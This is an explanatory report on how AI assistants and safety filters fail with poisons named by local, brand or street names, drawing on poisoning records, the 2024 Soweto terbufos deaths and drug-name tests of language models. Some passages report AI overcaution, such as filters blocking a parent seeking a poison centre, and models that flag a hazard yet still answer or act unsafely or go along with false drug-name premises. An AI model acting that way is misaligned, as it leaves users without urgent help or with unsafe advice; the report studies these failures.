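# How AI systems handle poisons, pesticides and drugs under local, brand and street names

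## Why does one poison have many names, and where can a safety system go wrong?

Most dangerous substances have several names. A chemist, a pharmacist and a farmer may each use a different word for the same substance, and one word may mean different substances in different places. People ask AI assistants, which are programs built on a large language model (a system that learns to write answers from very large amounts of text), about medicines, pesticides and household poisons in the words they use at home. An assistant that does not connect the word with the substance can miss the danger. This error can affect ordinary users, such as a parent, or a farm worker asking about a bottle whose contents they know by a nickname.

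### The kinds of name

Baking soda, a harmless substance, illustrates the different kinds of names a chemical can have. Its chemical name, which describes its composition, is sodium hydrogen carbonate. Its generic name, the standard non-brand name of a medicine or pesticide ingredient, is sodium bicarbonate. A brand name is the name a maker sells a product under, and many Americans know the powder as Arm & Hammer. Local names are the everyday words of one place or language, such as "baking soda" in America and "bicarbonate of soda" in Britain and Australia. A street name is slang for a drug or an informally sold product. Baking soda has little need for a street name, but "bicarb" shows how slang can develop from a formal name and then be used without it. All these names refer to a product's active ingredient, the chemical that produces its effect and usually its danger.

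Medicines have an official naming system to reduce this confusion. WHO's *Health products policy and standards* describes the international nonproprietary name, the formal version of a generic name, as unique, globally recognised and public property. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, CIOMS (2018), dates the naming programme to 1950 and says it is needed because one brand name can cover several active substances and companies often sell one substance under many brands. Regulators have also disagreed on names, so the drug called paracetamol in Europe is called acetaminophen in the United States. No such programme covers the everyday names people use in kitchens and markets.

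One substance can have several names, and one name can refer to several substances. "Soda" alone can mean a sweet drink, baking soda, washing soda (sodium carbonate) or caustic soda (sodium hydroxide, which burns skin). Names also change meaning or fall out of use. Nineteenth-century cooks used "saleratus" for both sodium and potassium bicarbonate, and few shoppers would know the word today. Brands can sell different ingredients under the same name in different countries and years.

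Pesticides in Rwanda show the scale of the problem. For *Pesticide Use and Safety Behaviors Among Farmers in Rwanda's Eastern Province*, Irimaso, Rwibutso and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 31 agricultural and veterinary officers and visited pesticide shops. They collected 56 names. Seven matched no known pesticide and may have been mishearings, misspellings or very local words. One was the name of a whole chemical class. The other 48 were 33 trade names and 15 active ingredients, and once the team identified what each trade name contained, these came to only 24 different active ingredients. Some products combined two ingredients under one name. One name belonged to a pesticide that is now illegal but that people still mentioned. Labels were often little help because many were in English, which most of the farmers do not read. This is direct evidence about names, but it comes from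 officers and shops, not from farmers.

Some products have no printed name. People sell *street pesticides* informally for home use, often poured into other containers and without a label. *Child and adolescent mortality associated with pesticide toxicity in Cape Town* describes extensive illegal sale of highly toxic products for home use in poor urban areas of South Africa, where residents want cheap, effective products against rats and cockroaches. *Pesticide retailers’ knowledge and handling practices in selected towns of Tanzania* records pesticides in containers made for drinking water, cooking oil or juice, and dry products in bags like those for sugar or salt.

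### Four steps from a word to a safe answer

Suppose a mother writes to an assistant: "My little girl put her hands in the moonsalt my sister got at the market. There's no label. Do I need to do anything?" In this invented example, "moonsalt" is a made-up neighbourhood name for a street pesticide.

The assistant must first recognize that "moonsalt" names a substance that could hurt someone. If it doesn't, it mistakes moonsalt for a bath product or seasoning and tells the mother to wipe the child's hands. The reply reads well and gives her no reason to doubt it.

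Next it must identify the substance. An assistant that has noticed a chemical may still mistake it for another product, such as laundry powder, and give accurate advice about the wrong substance. Sometimes nobody can identify the substance. In a review of Tanzanian hospital cases, *Acute Pesticide Poisoning in Children*, the agent was unknown for about half of the children, partly because no caregiver had been present.

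Once the assistant has identified the active ingredient, it must then know how that ingredient can cause harm. If it wrongly believes that the poison harms only people who swallow it, it may reassure a mother who says the poison is on her child's skin. The risk depends on more than the poison's name. Yong, Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, list the agent, the dose, the time, the route into the body, the formulation and the patient's other health conditions.

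Last, the assistant must give an answer that suits this user. Even if it gets everything else right, it can fail by writing four paragraphs on how the ingredient acts on nerves, giving advice meant for a worker spraying in overalls, or refusing to discuss poisons. A suitable answer briefly tells the mother to take off any clothing the powder has touched, rinse the skin with running water, keep the container, and immediately call a poison centre (a service that advises the public and clinicians on poisonings and records the cases) or the emergency number.

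A system can do well at one of these steps and badly at another. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a comparison of the three chatbots on drug questions in Thai, found that ChatGPT answered every question about adverse effects correctly, while all three did poorly at identifying drugs. This is close to direct evidence because the task was naming medicines in a local language. But each category had only four questions, too few to measure the size of the gap.

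If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work about 66% of the time. But an assistant that recognises it cannot identify moonsalt can still treat it as a possible poison and send the mother to people who can help. If it fails to notice that a poison may be involved, it has no reason to do this unless something else in the message, perhaps "no label", suggests danger.

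### The parts of an assistant, and how each one fails

A chatbot often has several components. The language model writes the reply. Developers may also add what Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) call guardrails in *Safeguarding large language models*. These sit between the user and the model, check what goes in and what comes out, and can block a text or replace it with a preset warning. A guardrail may be a lexicon, a fixed list of words that developers use to find or block text on a subject, or a guard model, a separate model that labels a user's message or an assistant's answer as safe or unsafe.

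The simplest failures occur in word lists. A list that contains only "sodium hydroxide" misses local names for the chemical, but adding "soda" also blocks cake recipes.

Guard models can generalise beyond a list, but they depend on what their makers trained them to detect. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba's model-building team, describes a typical one. Its harm categories include violence, illegal acts, and suicide and self-harm, but not accidental poisoning. If Qwen3Guard passed the mother's message as safe, it would be right by its own rules, since she wants nothing harmful. The policy does mention flagging harmful advice in a model's answers in general terms, but a falsely reassuring reply about a pesticide fits none of the listed categories. The language model behind the guard therefore has to do nearly all the work of recognising accidental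 poisonings. Qwen also produced part of the training data by choosing keywords for each category and having a model write prompts around them. Names missing from those keywords probably appear less often in the guard's training data, though the report does not test this.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a guard on the input cannot catch harm that arises in the reply to an innocent request, because it doesn't check the model's output. This applies to moonsalt, where the question is innocent and any harm would be in the answer.

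### Recognising a danger and still answering badly

A bad reply alone does not show which step failed. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a safety test for models that listen to speech, separates three causes: the model may miss the cue, it may perceive the cue but not act on it, or it may not know the right response even when the cue is written out. The test attributes a failure to the second cause only when a model handles the written cue, recognises the spoken one when asked, and still fails on the audio alone. A matched-name test applies similar logic to substances by repeating the same question with only the name changed. The name is the likely cause if the answer is good for the generic name and bad for the local one, while bad answers to both mean the problem lies in a later step.

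Direct evidence on poisons is scarce, but related tasks show that the second cause is common. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts that are riskier for older people than for others, and separately asked each model to judge whether the prompts were safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 95.2% of them unsafe but gave safe answers to only 45.0%, so on at least half of the prompts it recognised the risk and still answered unsafely. The standard was strict, since a safe reply had to mention the age-related risk as well as avoid harm, and most of the unsafe replies failed on just one of these counts. The gap is not inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged fewer prompts (79.6%) but gave safe answers to more (89.8%).

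*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example from mental health. It compared how well three models sorted messages into types of crisis, and GPT-4o mini agreed best with the human experts. But when five models replied to such messages, GPT-4o mini was among the three that gave markedly more unsafe replies, while GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 gave very few.

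Both studies used models that are now old. So did *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as software agents that carry out tasks with digital tools. The models recognised over 98% of risks in the abstract and on average 78.2% in a record of specific actions, but they acted safely only 13.3% of the time.

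The nearest evidence for current models comes from robots. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. One task is to peel a tatty label off a canister of sodium hydroxide (caustic soda). The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. In 73% of the episodes that ended unsafely, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, and in settings with a single answer the share was 90%. Evidently, stronger models can still notice a danger and fail to act on it. The result applies only partly to names, because Alt always gave the model the information that reveals the hazard, whereas a mother who writes "moonsalt" supplies much less.

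### Counting the errors

Researchers score a filter by counting its right and wrong decisions. For example, a hypothetical filter might read 1,000 messages, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly dangerous items that the filter finds: 60 of 100, or 0.60. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly dangerous: 60 of 80, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, from 0 to 1:

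F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

This filter is right about 94% of all messages even though it misses 40 dangers in 100, so accuracy alone makes it look better than it is. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either is low. Fan and colleagues tested OpenAI's omni-moderation filter on their prompts about older people and found a precision of 0.989 and a recall of 0.057. Its alarms were almost always right, but it missed about 94% of the risky prompts. The ordinary average of the two numbers would be 0.52, while the F1 score was 0.108.

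Precision also depends on the share of dangerous messages in the test. If the invented filter received 500 dangerous and 500 harmless messages and made errors at the same rates, its precision would rise from 0.75 to about 0.96. Fan and colleagues' prompts are half risky and half safe. In everyday traffic, where few messages concern a poisoning, a larger share of the same filter's alarms would be false.

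False alarms of this kind are called over-flagging, the treatment of harmless text as dangerous. Developers who reduce over-flagging often make their system miss more real dangers, and the reverse is also true. Qwen's guard, for example, has a label for controversial cases besides "safe" and "unsafe". Its strict mode counts these cases as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. Switching the largest version from strict to loose raised its F1 score from 0.689 to 0.828 on ToxicChat, a standard set of test prompts, but lowered it from 0.914 to 0.760 on another set, Aegis. Neither setting is correct in general, because much depends on where the people who labelled the test drew the line between safe and unsafe.

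Current models also make this error. Alt repeated each robot task without the hazard, for instance with a wooden spoon in place of the knife, and the safest models showed signs of overcaution. In a chat about household products, overcaution might mean a warning about baking soda in a cake, which is a nuisance. It is far more harmful when a filter reacts to "child" and "pesticide" in one message and blocks a mother who needs the number of a poison centre.

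## What do poisoning records show when people know a substance only by its local name?

Staff at hospitals and poison centres often fail to learn what a patient swallowed or touched, even though they can ask follow-up questions, examine the patient and sometimes test blood. Their failure rate is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI assistant to identify a substance from a typed message alone. It is only a rough guide because none of the studies below involved an AI system, and because hospitals seldom record the word the family used. "Unknown" in a patient's folder may mean that nobody knew the product, that a mother gave a local name the doctor did not recognise, or that the doctor knew the answer and left it out.

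### How often the product stays unknown

The worst figures come from Tanzania, where trained recorders searched the 2006 registers and patient folders of ten health facilities for *Acute pesticide poisoning amongst adolescent girls and women in northern Tanzania* (Lekei, Ngowi and colleagues, 2020). They found 108 women and girls aged ten or over with a diagnosis of pesticide poisoning. The agent was unknown in 65 cases (60.2%). In another 22 (20.3%), staff had written only a loose description, such as "rat poison", "livestock dip" or food contaminated with an unknown pesticide. About 80% of the cases therefore had no specific agent on record, and only 21 did.

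In Chitwan, a farming district of Nepal, doctors and nurses at four hospitals checked the emergency registers every day for nine months in 2015. They interviewed each poisoned patient or the nearest relative, using a form adapted from the WHO's. *Pesticide poisoning in Chitwan, Nepal* (Gyenwali, Vaidya and colleagues, 2017) reports 439 cases. The chemical was unknown in 16.6% of them.

The lowest figure, 5.9%, is from Anuradhapura, a rural district of Sri Lanka. *Changing epidemiologic patterns of deliberate self poisoning in a rural district* (Senarathna, Jayamanna and colleagues, 2012) covered every hospital there with inpatient beds for 17 months. Of 1,572 pesticide poisonings, 92 involved an unknown pesticide.

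*Poisoning Cases Reported to Poison Information Centre, Ahmedabad, India* (Pagdhune, Kunal and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,373 poisonings of every kind. The chemical could not be established in 52.5% of them. The paper mentions insecticides with local trade names whose composition was unclear, one of the few examples in this literature of a local name being recorded but not helping. *Acute pesticide poisoning in South Africa* (Stephen, 2026) covers 8,766 pesticide cases from the national poison helpline between 2015 and 2025. The largest category is "Unknown", with 2,078 cases, followed by pyrethroids, a common group of household insecticides, with 1,176.

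| Study | Cases | How staff learned what the poison was | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekei and colleagues, Tanzania | 108 | Registers and patient folders | 60.2%, plus 20.3% described only loosely |
| Pagdhune and colleagues, India | 1,373 (all poisons) | Case histories, with details from the treating doctor | 52.5% |
| Stephen, South Africa | 8,766 | Poison helpline cases | 23.7% |
| Gyenwali and colleagues, Nepal | 439 | Interviews with patients or relatives | 16.6% |
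| Senarathna and colleagues, Sri Lanka | 1,572 | Staff usually saw the label, the bottle or remains of the poison | 5.9% |

### Why the figures differ so much

One possible reason, based on the last row, is that staff at the small hospitals in Anuradhapura usually confirmed a poisoning by looking at the product, while the researchers in Tanzania relied on whatever busy clinicians had written down. Many families in Anuradhapura must therefore have had something to show the staff.

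Poor note-taking is only part of the reason that records omit the poison. *Acute Pesticide Poisoning in Children* compares a review of Tanzanian hospital cases from 2005 with a 2006 study in which staff were trained to record every case. Missing information about the circumstances and the outcome fell by about half, but missing information about the poison fell by only about 20%. The comparison is loose, since the 2005 review covered 30 facilities and the 2006 study ten, but it suggests that in many cases staff left the poison out because they could not find out what it was.

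Definitions explain much of the rest. The Nepalese results sort poisons by chemical class, so a patient who had taken an organophosphate (one of a large family of insecticides) counts as identified even if nobody knew which one. The Sri Lankan results have a separate category for "other and unknown" organophosphates, with 248 cases, and some of those patients belong among the unidentified too. A much larger Sri Lankan study shows the effect of counting them. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Buckley, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) covers 34,902 patients at nine hospitals from 2002 to 2019, and reports that the pesticide was unknown for 15–20% of them, including patients for whom staff knew only the class. This is about three times the Anuradhapura figure, which is also from Sri Lanka.

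The patients also differ from typical users of an AI assistant. In Chitwan, 89.5% had poisoned themselves deliberately, and someone who has done that may be unable or unwilling to say what they took. A parent who finds a child with an open packet has good reason to be frank but may know less about what the child took.

### What people report and what laboratories find

Even when a poison is recorded as identified, the name may be wrong, and only a laboratory test can show this. In Sri Lanka, Buckley and colleagues tested blood from patients whose poison the staff believed they knew, and the results confirmed the history in 95% of cases.

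The researchers then tested stored samples from 638 patients, concentrating on severe poisonings with no known cause. In 180 of the unknown cases, the tests found at least one pesticide. In another 180 patients, whose histories already included a pesticide, the tests found others that the histories had missed. Some of the pesticides were never legal in Sri Lanka during the study, so local shop labels would not have helped identify them. The laboratory tested for 31 pesticides and could have missed others.

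Doctors who treat recreational drug users see a similar pattern. *Self-discharge during treatment for acute recreational drug toxicity*, a study of emergency departments in seven European countries, notes that tests often confirm the drugs patients report but frequently find others as well.

Names were far less reliable in Cape Town. *Child and adolescent mortality associated with pesticide toxicity in Cape Town* reviews 54 deaths of people under 18 handled by one mortuary between 2010 and 2019. Pathologists requested toxicology in 50 cases, and 41 results had arrived when the study ended. Terbufos, an organophosphate that South Africa had registered for farm use only, was present in 29 of those 41 cases (71%).

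The files often named a different poison from the one the laboratory found. In eight cases pathologists had described black granules in the stomach as aldicarb, an insecticide from a different class, the carbamates. The laboratory found aldicarb in none of the eight and terbufos in five. In five other files, investigators had recorded the brand name of a commercial rat bait. The real bait comes as pink pellets and stops blood from clotting. Autopsies in three of the five cases found grey or black granules instead, and the laboratory detected terbufos in three. People had evidently begun to use the brand name for any rat poison.

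The Cape Town researchers have a plausible explanation for this. The maker withdrew aldicarb in 2013, and the government banned it in 2016. Terbufos remained legal on farms and, like aldicarb, comes as small dark granules, so sellers could put it in the same unlabelled bags, and buyers and pathologists kept using the old name. The South African Veterinary Association (SAVA, 2020) also reported that people often assumed the granules in poisoned bait were aldicarb, although terbufos was present in 50% of the positive samples in 2018 and 68% in 2019.

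Packaging is the most likely explanation for the contrast, although the Sri Lankan patients and Cape Town children are not matched groups and the Cape Town numbers are small. A farmer who has read a label can repeat the name correctly, while a family with an unlabelled bag knows only what the seller or neighbours call it.

Laboratory tests can also miss a pesticide. In six of the Cape Town cases, the tests found medicines or other drugs but no pesticide, although two of those children had black granules in the stomach. Most samples were stored for months or years before testing, and pesticides break down in stored blood.

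### The Soweto deaths

The same confusion arose publicly in October 2024, when six children in Naledi, a part of Soweto, died after eating snacks and many people blamed bad food. The Department of Health's *Statement from the Minister of Health regarding the recent food based illnesses* (2024), issued on 20 October, described a wave of sudden illnesses and deaths that people attributed to snacks from foreign-owned *spaza* shops, the small groceries of South African townships.

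Four days later, the police commissioner of Gauteng province told reporters that forensic reports on 11 child deaths, six from that year and five from 2023, all pointed to carbamates. Daily Maverick's *Race against time to find banned insecticides possibly linked to food poisoning* (2024) reports both his announcement and a comment from the health department's spokesman, who said the authorities were no closer to knowing what had killed the six children who died that year. In Down To Earth's *Dangerous pesticides are a problem in South Africa*, a researcher on street pesticides recalls that aldicarb was publicly blamed.

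On 26 October the National Institute for Communicable Diseases brought together pathologists, toxicologists, paediatricians and epidemiologists to review the medical files and post-mortem results. On 28 October the health minister announced that all six children had died of terbufos poisoning. The Department of Health's *Statement by the Minister of Health regarding recent food-based illnesses and fatalities* (2024) explains that the earlier, mistaken carbamate finding came from post-mortem observations and was later disproved by toxicology. Police had arrested four people for trading in aldicarb, a carbamate, but it did not cause these deaths.

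Official statements therefore support the usual account that the police named carbamates and the national institute later found terbufos. The statements differ slightly on who did the testing: the minister credited "our Toxicologists", while Ramaphosa (2024), in *Address by President Cyril Ramaphosa on deaths of children*, credited the institute. The correction from carbamates to terbufos covered only the six deaths of 2024. Ramaphosa attributed the deaths of six other children in 2023 to aldicarb, a carbamate, so the police may have been right about the earlier cases, although they had counted five deaths.

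It is still unclear how the poison reached the children. The minister said on 28 October that a crisp packet from one child's pocket had tested negative. The next month Ramaphosa said that stringent testing had found traces of terbufos on the inside and outside of a packet, and that there was evidence of it at three of 84 shops in the area. *Pesticide & Agricultural stock Remedies Poisoning* (Cele, 2026), by the health department's head of environmental health, still described the source as unconfirmed in January 2026.

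An assistant that searched the news on 25 October 2024 would have found a senior police officer naming the wrong class of chemical, but a search three days later would have found the right one. Up-to-date sources help, but in the first days after a poisoning they can be wrong about the most important fact, the class of chemical involved.

*Banning of Terbufos in South Africa* (Ministerial Advisory Committee on Food Borne Illness, 2025) reports that forensic laboratories had linked at least 375 deaths to terbufos in 2023 and 2024. Doctors must by law notify the government of pesticide poisonings, and they had notified it of 453 cases in children in the year before the report. But the notification data did not include the name of the poison, so they could not show that terbufos was a problem.

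### One local name, several chemicals

The local name *halephirimi*, also spelled *galephirimi*, came up repeatedly in coverage of the Soweto deaths. Daily Maverick translates it as "you will not see the sunset", while *How many more must die?* (Majadibodu, 2026) gives "the sun won't set". Neither translation indicates what the product contains, and the sources disagree about that too.

In Briefly's *Expert Warns Against Using Dangerous Chemicals in Homes*, which relays a report from another news site, the toxicologist Gerhard Verdoorn equates the name with aldicarb, a carbamate. Ramaphosa called it an organophosphate, without saying which one, and mentioned it separately from aldicarb and terbufos. Majadibodu treats it as the common name for terbufos. The Western Cape health department, in a statement that Daily Maverick quotes, used it as an example of an "unknown street pesticide".

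All four could be right about some bag at some time. *Organophosphate poisoning* (van Zyl-Smit and Richards, 2019), an editorial by two hospital specialists, describes how the black powder that street sellers offer as rat poison changed between 2015 and 2018. It went from pure aldicarb to mostly a mixture of carbamates and organophosphates, sometimes with amitraz, a tick treatment for livestock that acts on the brain. The bags did not list their contents. If people kept using the name *halephirimi* while the powder changed, a dictionary entry that gives it a single active ingredient cannot stay correct for long.

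The Western Cape wording is the least informative of the four and the safest to rely on. An assistant that answered "halephirimi is aldicarb" would agree with a toxicologist but could still be wrong about a particular bag. The sources agree that the name refers to a highly toxic street pesticide, which is enough to justify urgent help.

### Why the chemical class matters to treatment

Mistaking an organophosphate for a carbamate is less serious than some other errors, because both classes block cholinesterase, an enzyme that switches off signals between nerves and muscles or glands. When those signals continue, the patient may drool, sweat, vomit and struggle to breathe. Hospitals use the same antidote, atropine, against both classes, as the minister reminded clinicians in his statement of 28 October, so early treatment in Soweto could have been the same under either name.

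The difference between carbamate and organophosphate poisoning shows later. Van Zyl-Smit and Richards explain that a carbamate's effect on the enzyme is reversible, so long paralysis is unlikely and patients usually spend less time on a ventilator. Organophosphates can leave lasting nerve damage. Stephen describes a two-year-old girl poisoned by a cockroach killer containing three organophosphates. She spent four days on a ventilator. Six days later she became extremely agitated, made strange movements and could not speak, and she took another ten days to recover. If doctors know the poison is an organophosphate, they know to keep watching a child who seems better.

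Other products sold against pests need different treatment. Amitraz poisoning can look like organophosphate poisoning because it causes drowsiness and pinpoint pupils, but the patient does not have heavy secretions or twitching muscles. Staff mostly support the patient's breathing and circulation until the poison wears off, and give atropine only if the heart becomes dangerously slow. Anticoagulant rat baits, which include the pink pellets from Cape Town, prevent clotting. Any bleeding starts one to three days later, and the antidote is vitamin K.

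The phrase "rat poison" can therefore mislead. Stephen lists observation at home as the standard approach for children after a small accidental exposure to an anticoagulant bait. The same advice could be fatal for a child who has eaten street granules containing terbufos, because the Ministerial Advisory Committee found that many victims, especially children, die before they reach a health facility. No study here tested whether AI assistants make this mistake, but an assistant that learned about rat poison mainly from countries where shops sell anticoagulant baits could easily make it.

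"Dip" causes a similar but milder problem. Stephen's slides give "cattle dip" as the everyday name for amitraz, but Lekei and colleagues had to class "livestock dip" as an unidentified product. The word describes how farmers use the liquid, and the chemical varies from place to place.

### Names that translate as food

Some local names sound harmless in translation. Aluminium phosphide is a solid fumigant that protects stored grain from insects and rodents. Iranians call it the "rice tablet", according to *An update on toxicology of aluminum phosphide* and *Mortality from aluminum phosphide poisoning in Kermanshah Province, Iran*. In Pakistan, people call it "wheat pills", according to *Suicide by poisoning in Pakistan*. The names make sense to people who store grain, because they refer to the crop the product protects.

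Suppose a grandmother asks an assistant in Persian whether it matters that a toddler was playing next to the rice tablets. A translation program could render every word correctly without conveying the danger. In English, "rice tablet" suggests a snack or a food supplement, so the assistant might reassure her.

The setting can add to the confusion, because the fumigant releases a toxic gas that can harm people who have swallowed nothing. Stephen reports a South African family of five who came to hospital with vomiting, dizziness and diarrhoea after phosphide poisoning. Their newborn baby suddenly collapsed and later died. The first symptoms are easy to mistake for food poisoning, especially if the only clue is a name with "rice" in it. The treatment also differs from that for organophosphates. *Treatment of critical aluminum phosphide (rice tablet) poisoning with high-dose insulin* describes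 it as supportive, with mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure.

Yet these names are in one respect easier to handle than *halephirimi*, because medical authors consistently link them, in English, to a single chemical. Rasheed, Hassan and colleagues (2025), for example, titled their paper *Neurological Manifestations of Aluminum Phosphide (Wheat-Pill/Rice-Pill) Poisoning*. A system that had learned this connection could use it with some confidence if it also considered the country and the rest of the message, since someone who asks about rice tablets while comparing breakfast cereals is probably asking about food.

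### How poison centres question callers

Poison centres deal with uncertain names by asking for many other details. The Tygerberg centre in Cape Town takes calls from all over South Africa, and its staff fill in a standard form for each one. In *Toxicovigilance I*, Veale, Wium and Müller took details of the patient, the type of exposure and the time from exposure to call from a year of these forms. The form in Ahmedabad covers the patient's occupation, the route into the body and whether the exposure was sudden or long-term. It also covers the patient's state on arrival at hospital, such as whether they were conscious.

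In *Doctors experiences on the quality of care for pesticide poisoning patients*, doctors in Kampala, Uganda, say they ask similar questions at the bedside about the likely cause, the time, the route, the quantity and any first aid already given. One paediatric doctor complained that most caregivers "cannot explain what the child took because they come rushing". Sometimes the examination pointed to something other than what the caregiver had said.

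This is why staff ask for the container. Its label gives the active ingredient and concentration, which the brand name alone may not. The amount left helps to show how much could be missing. Even an unlabelled bag may hold enough residue for a laboratory to test. When official files did not identify the pesticide after a death, Sri Lankan researchers went back to the family to look for the container, as *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* describes.

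The container can also mislead, because sellers often reuse food and drink containers. A careful questioner therefore asks whether the product was in its original packaging before trusting what is printed on it. If there is no label, it helps to ask the caller whether the product was a liquid, a powder or granules, what colour it was, what it was in and which pest it was for. The answers narrow the possibilities but don't identify the chemical with certainty. In Cape Town, for example, trained pathologists looked at dark granules and named the wrong chemical.

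Doctors can misdiagnose a poisoning when they have no exposure history. *Application of a New Established System for Toxic Doses in Children* reports on children poisoned by anticoagulant rat baits. Doctors first misdiagnosed 16 of the 17 children with no available exposure history, compared with 5 of the 40 with a known accidental exposure. Delay probably also contributed, because all 17 reached hospital a week or more after the poisoning, when fewer people would suspect a poison.

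When nobody can name the substance, clinicians rely on the patient's signs. For an unknown pesticide, Stephen advises taking a good history and then examining the patient for a *toxidrome*, a group of signs that together point to one class of poison. Doctors support breathing and circulation, remove what poison they can from the skin or gut, and choose an antidote to fit the signs. Blood tests can also help identify the class. In Ahmedabad, where the chemical was unknown in more than half of the cases, Pagdhune and colleagues found low cholinesterase activity in the red blood cells of 41% of patients, which suggests an organophosphate or a carbamate.

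An assistant can ask the same questions as a poison centre, but it cannot examine a child or test blood. If the person already has trouble breathing, is unusually drowsy or is having a seizure, the assistant should tell the user to call emergency services before asking anything about the name.

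## Do language models know what a brand or traditional name contains?

When nobody can read out a label, an assistant depends on what its language model learned about the name in training. Brand names are the easiest to test because researchers can check a model's answers against official databases that list each brand's ingredients. Local names rarely have such a record. Tests on medicines therefore probably show models near their best. None of the studies below tested models on pesticides or household poisons.

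### Swapping names in exam questions

Early work on this question used medical exams. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. A question about ibuprofen, for instance, could become a question about Advil with the same right answer. The researchers called this matched-name test for medicines RABBITS.

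To swap generic and brand names fairly, the team started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brands from RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's database of drug names. They removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today", because automatic replacement would have garbled the questions. They also looked for brands that did not fit the context, such as a skin cream in a question about an injection. A physician chose one brand for each drug, which gave 525 pairs, and two physicians dropped any questions that had become ambiguous, which left 726.

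Across 23 models, scores fell by about four percentage points on average.

| Model | Score with generic names | Score with brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.6% | 84.9% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

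GPT-4o answered 21 fewer of the 726 questions correctly with brand names. That drop is small, but 21 of the 23 models did worse. The scores need some caution because GPT-3.5 got 97.3% on the original questions, well ahead of the newer and stronger GPT-4o, and better medical knowledge is very unlikely to be the reason.

When Gallifant and colleagues asked the models to match brand names to generic names, again in multiple-choice questions, the larger ones were right more than 97% of the time. They still lost marks when a question used the less familiar name, so not knowing the brands explains little of the fall in scores.

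Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They compared the exams with Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those from MedMCQA. A model that has memorised a question's wording could get it wrong when a word changes. If so, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, where the overlap was greater, but they fell less. Perhaps a model can still recognise a memorised question with one word changed. Versions of Llama 3 8B that developers had trained further on medical material provide better support for the memorisation explanation. The best of them scored 85% on the original questions and 70% on those with swapped drug names, a drop of 15 points, while the plain model dropped 7 points, from 60% to 53%.

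Brand names also appear far less often than generic names in training data. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times, roughly a 200-fold difference. Local names for unlabelled pesticides are presumably rarer still, though this study includes no counts for them.

### What later tests add

Nobody appears to have published RABBITS scores for the models of 2025 and 2026. The closest follow-up, *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), tested how models use the knowledge they have. It gave five models requests that treated two names for one drug as two different drugs. One such request would be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied all 50 times. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but still refused fewer than half of the requests.

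The stronger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason when the researchers told them they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs first. But ordinary users do not write such reminders. Someone who believes that a brand and its generic version are different medicines may take both, and a model that goes along with the mistake makes this more likely. The models are now old, and newer ones may well behave better.

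Multiple-choice matching also overstates what a model knows, because the right answer is among the options. Chen, Gamble and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments*. Models had to find the WHO classification code for a product name by working down a five-level tree, from the part of the body a drug acts on to the single substance. GPT-4o reached the exact substance for 78.4% of product names from a Canadian government database, but only 39.4% of names from RABBITS.

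The likely reason is the spelling of the names. In the Canadian data, 43.0% of the product names contained the generic name or formed part of it, compared with only 1.4% in the RABBITS data. GPT-4o did well when the name revealed the ingredient and much worse when it had to identify the product without that clue. The scores also depend on how well a model classifies drugs, since it can identify the ingredient and still choose the wrong branch of the tree. GPT-4o chose the wrong branch at the first level for 18% of the RABBITS names.

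A language model can still fail to identify a regional brand. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes the extra training of a medical model and includes an example in which a user asks what a certain brand is. The brand contains ebastine, an antihistamine, and a good answer must not confuse it with a hormone product that has a similar name. Before the extra training, the model replied that it could not identify the drug from the brand name alone, and scored zero. Afterwards it named ebastine. This one example doesn't show how common such gaps are. Admitting ignorance scored no better than a wrong guess would have, although it is much safer than a wrong guess if the product might be a poison.

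New products are a further problem because a model's training stops at some date. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, added the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the tested models' training had ended, to passages of medical text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most accurately, and small models and those specialised in medicine did poorly.

### Guessing from the ending of a name

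A model can give a sensible answer about a medicine it knows nothing about, because a drug's official name can indicate its class. WHO assigns standard endings to many classes of drug, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics related to penicillin. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how far models rely on these cues.

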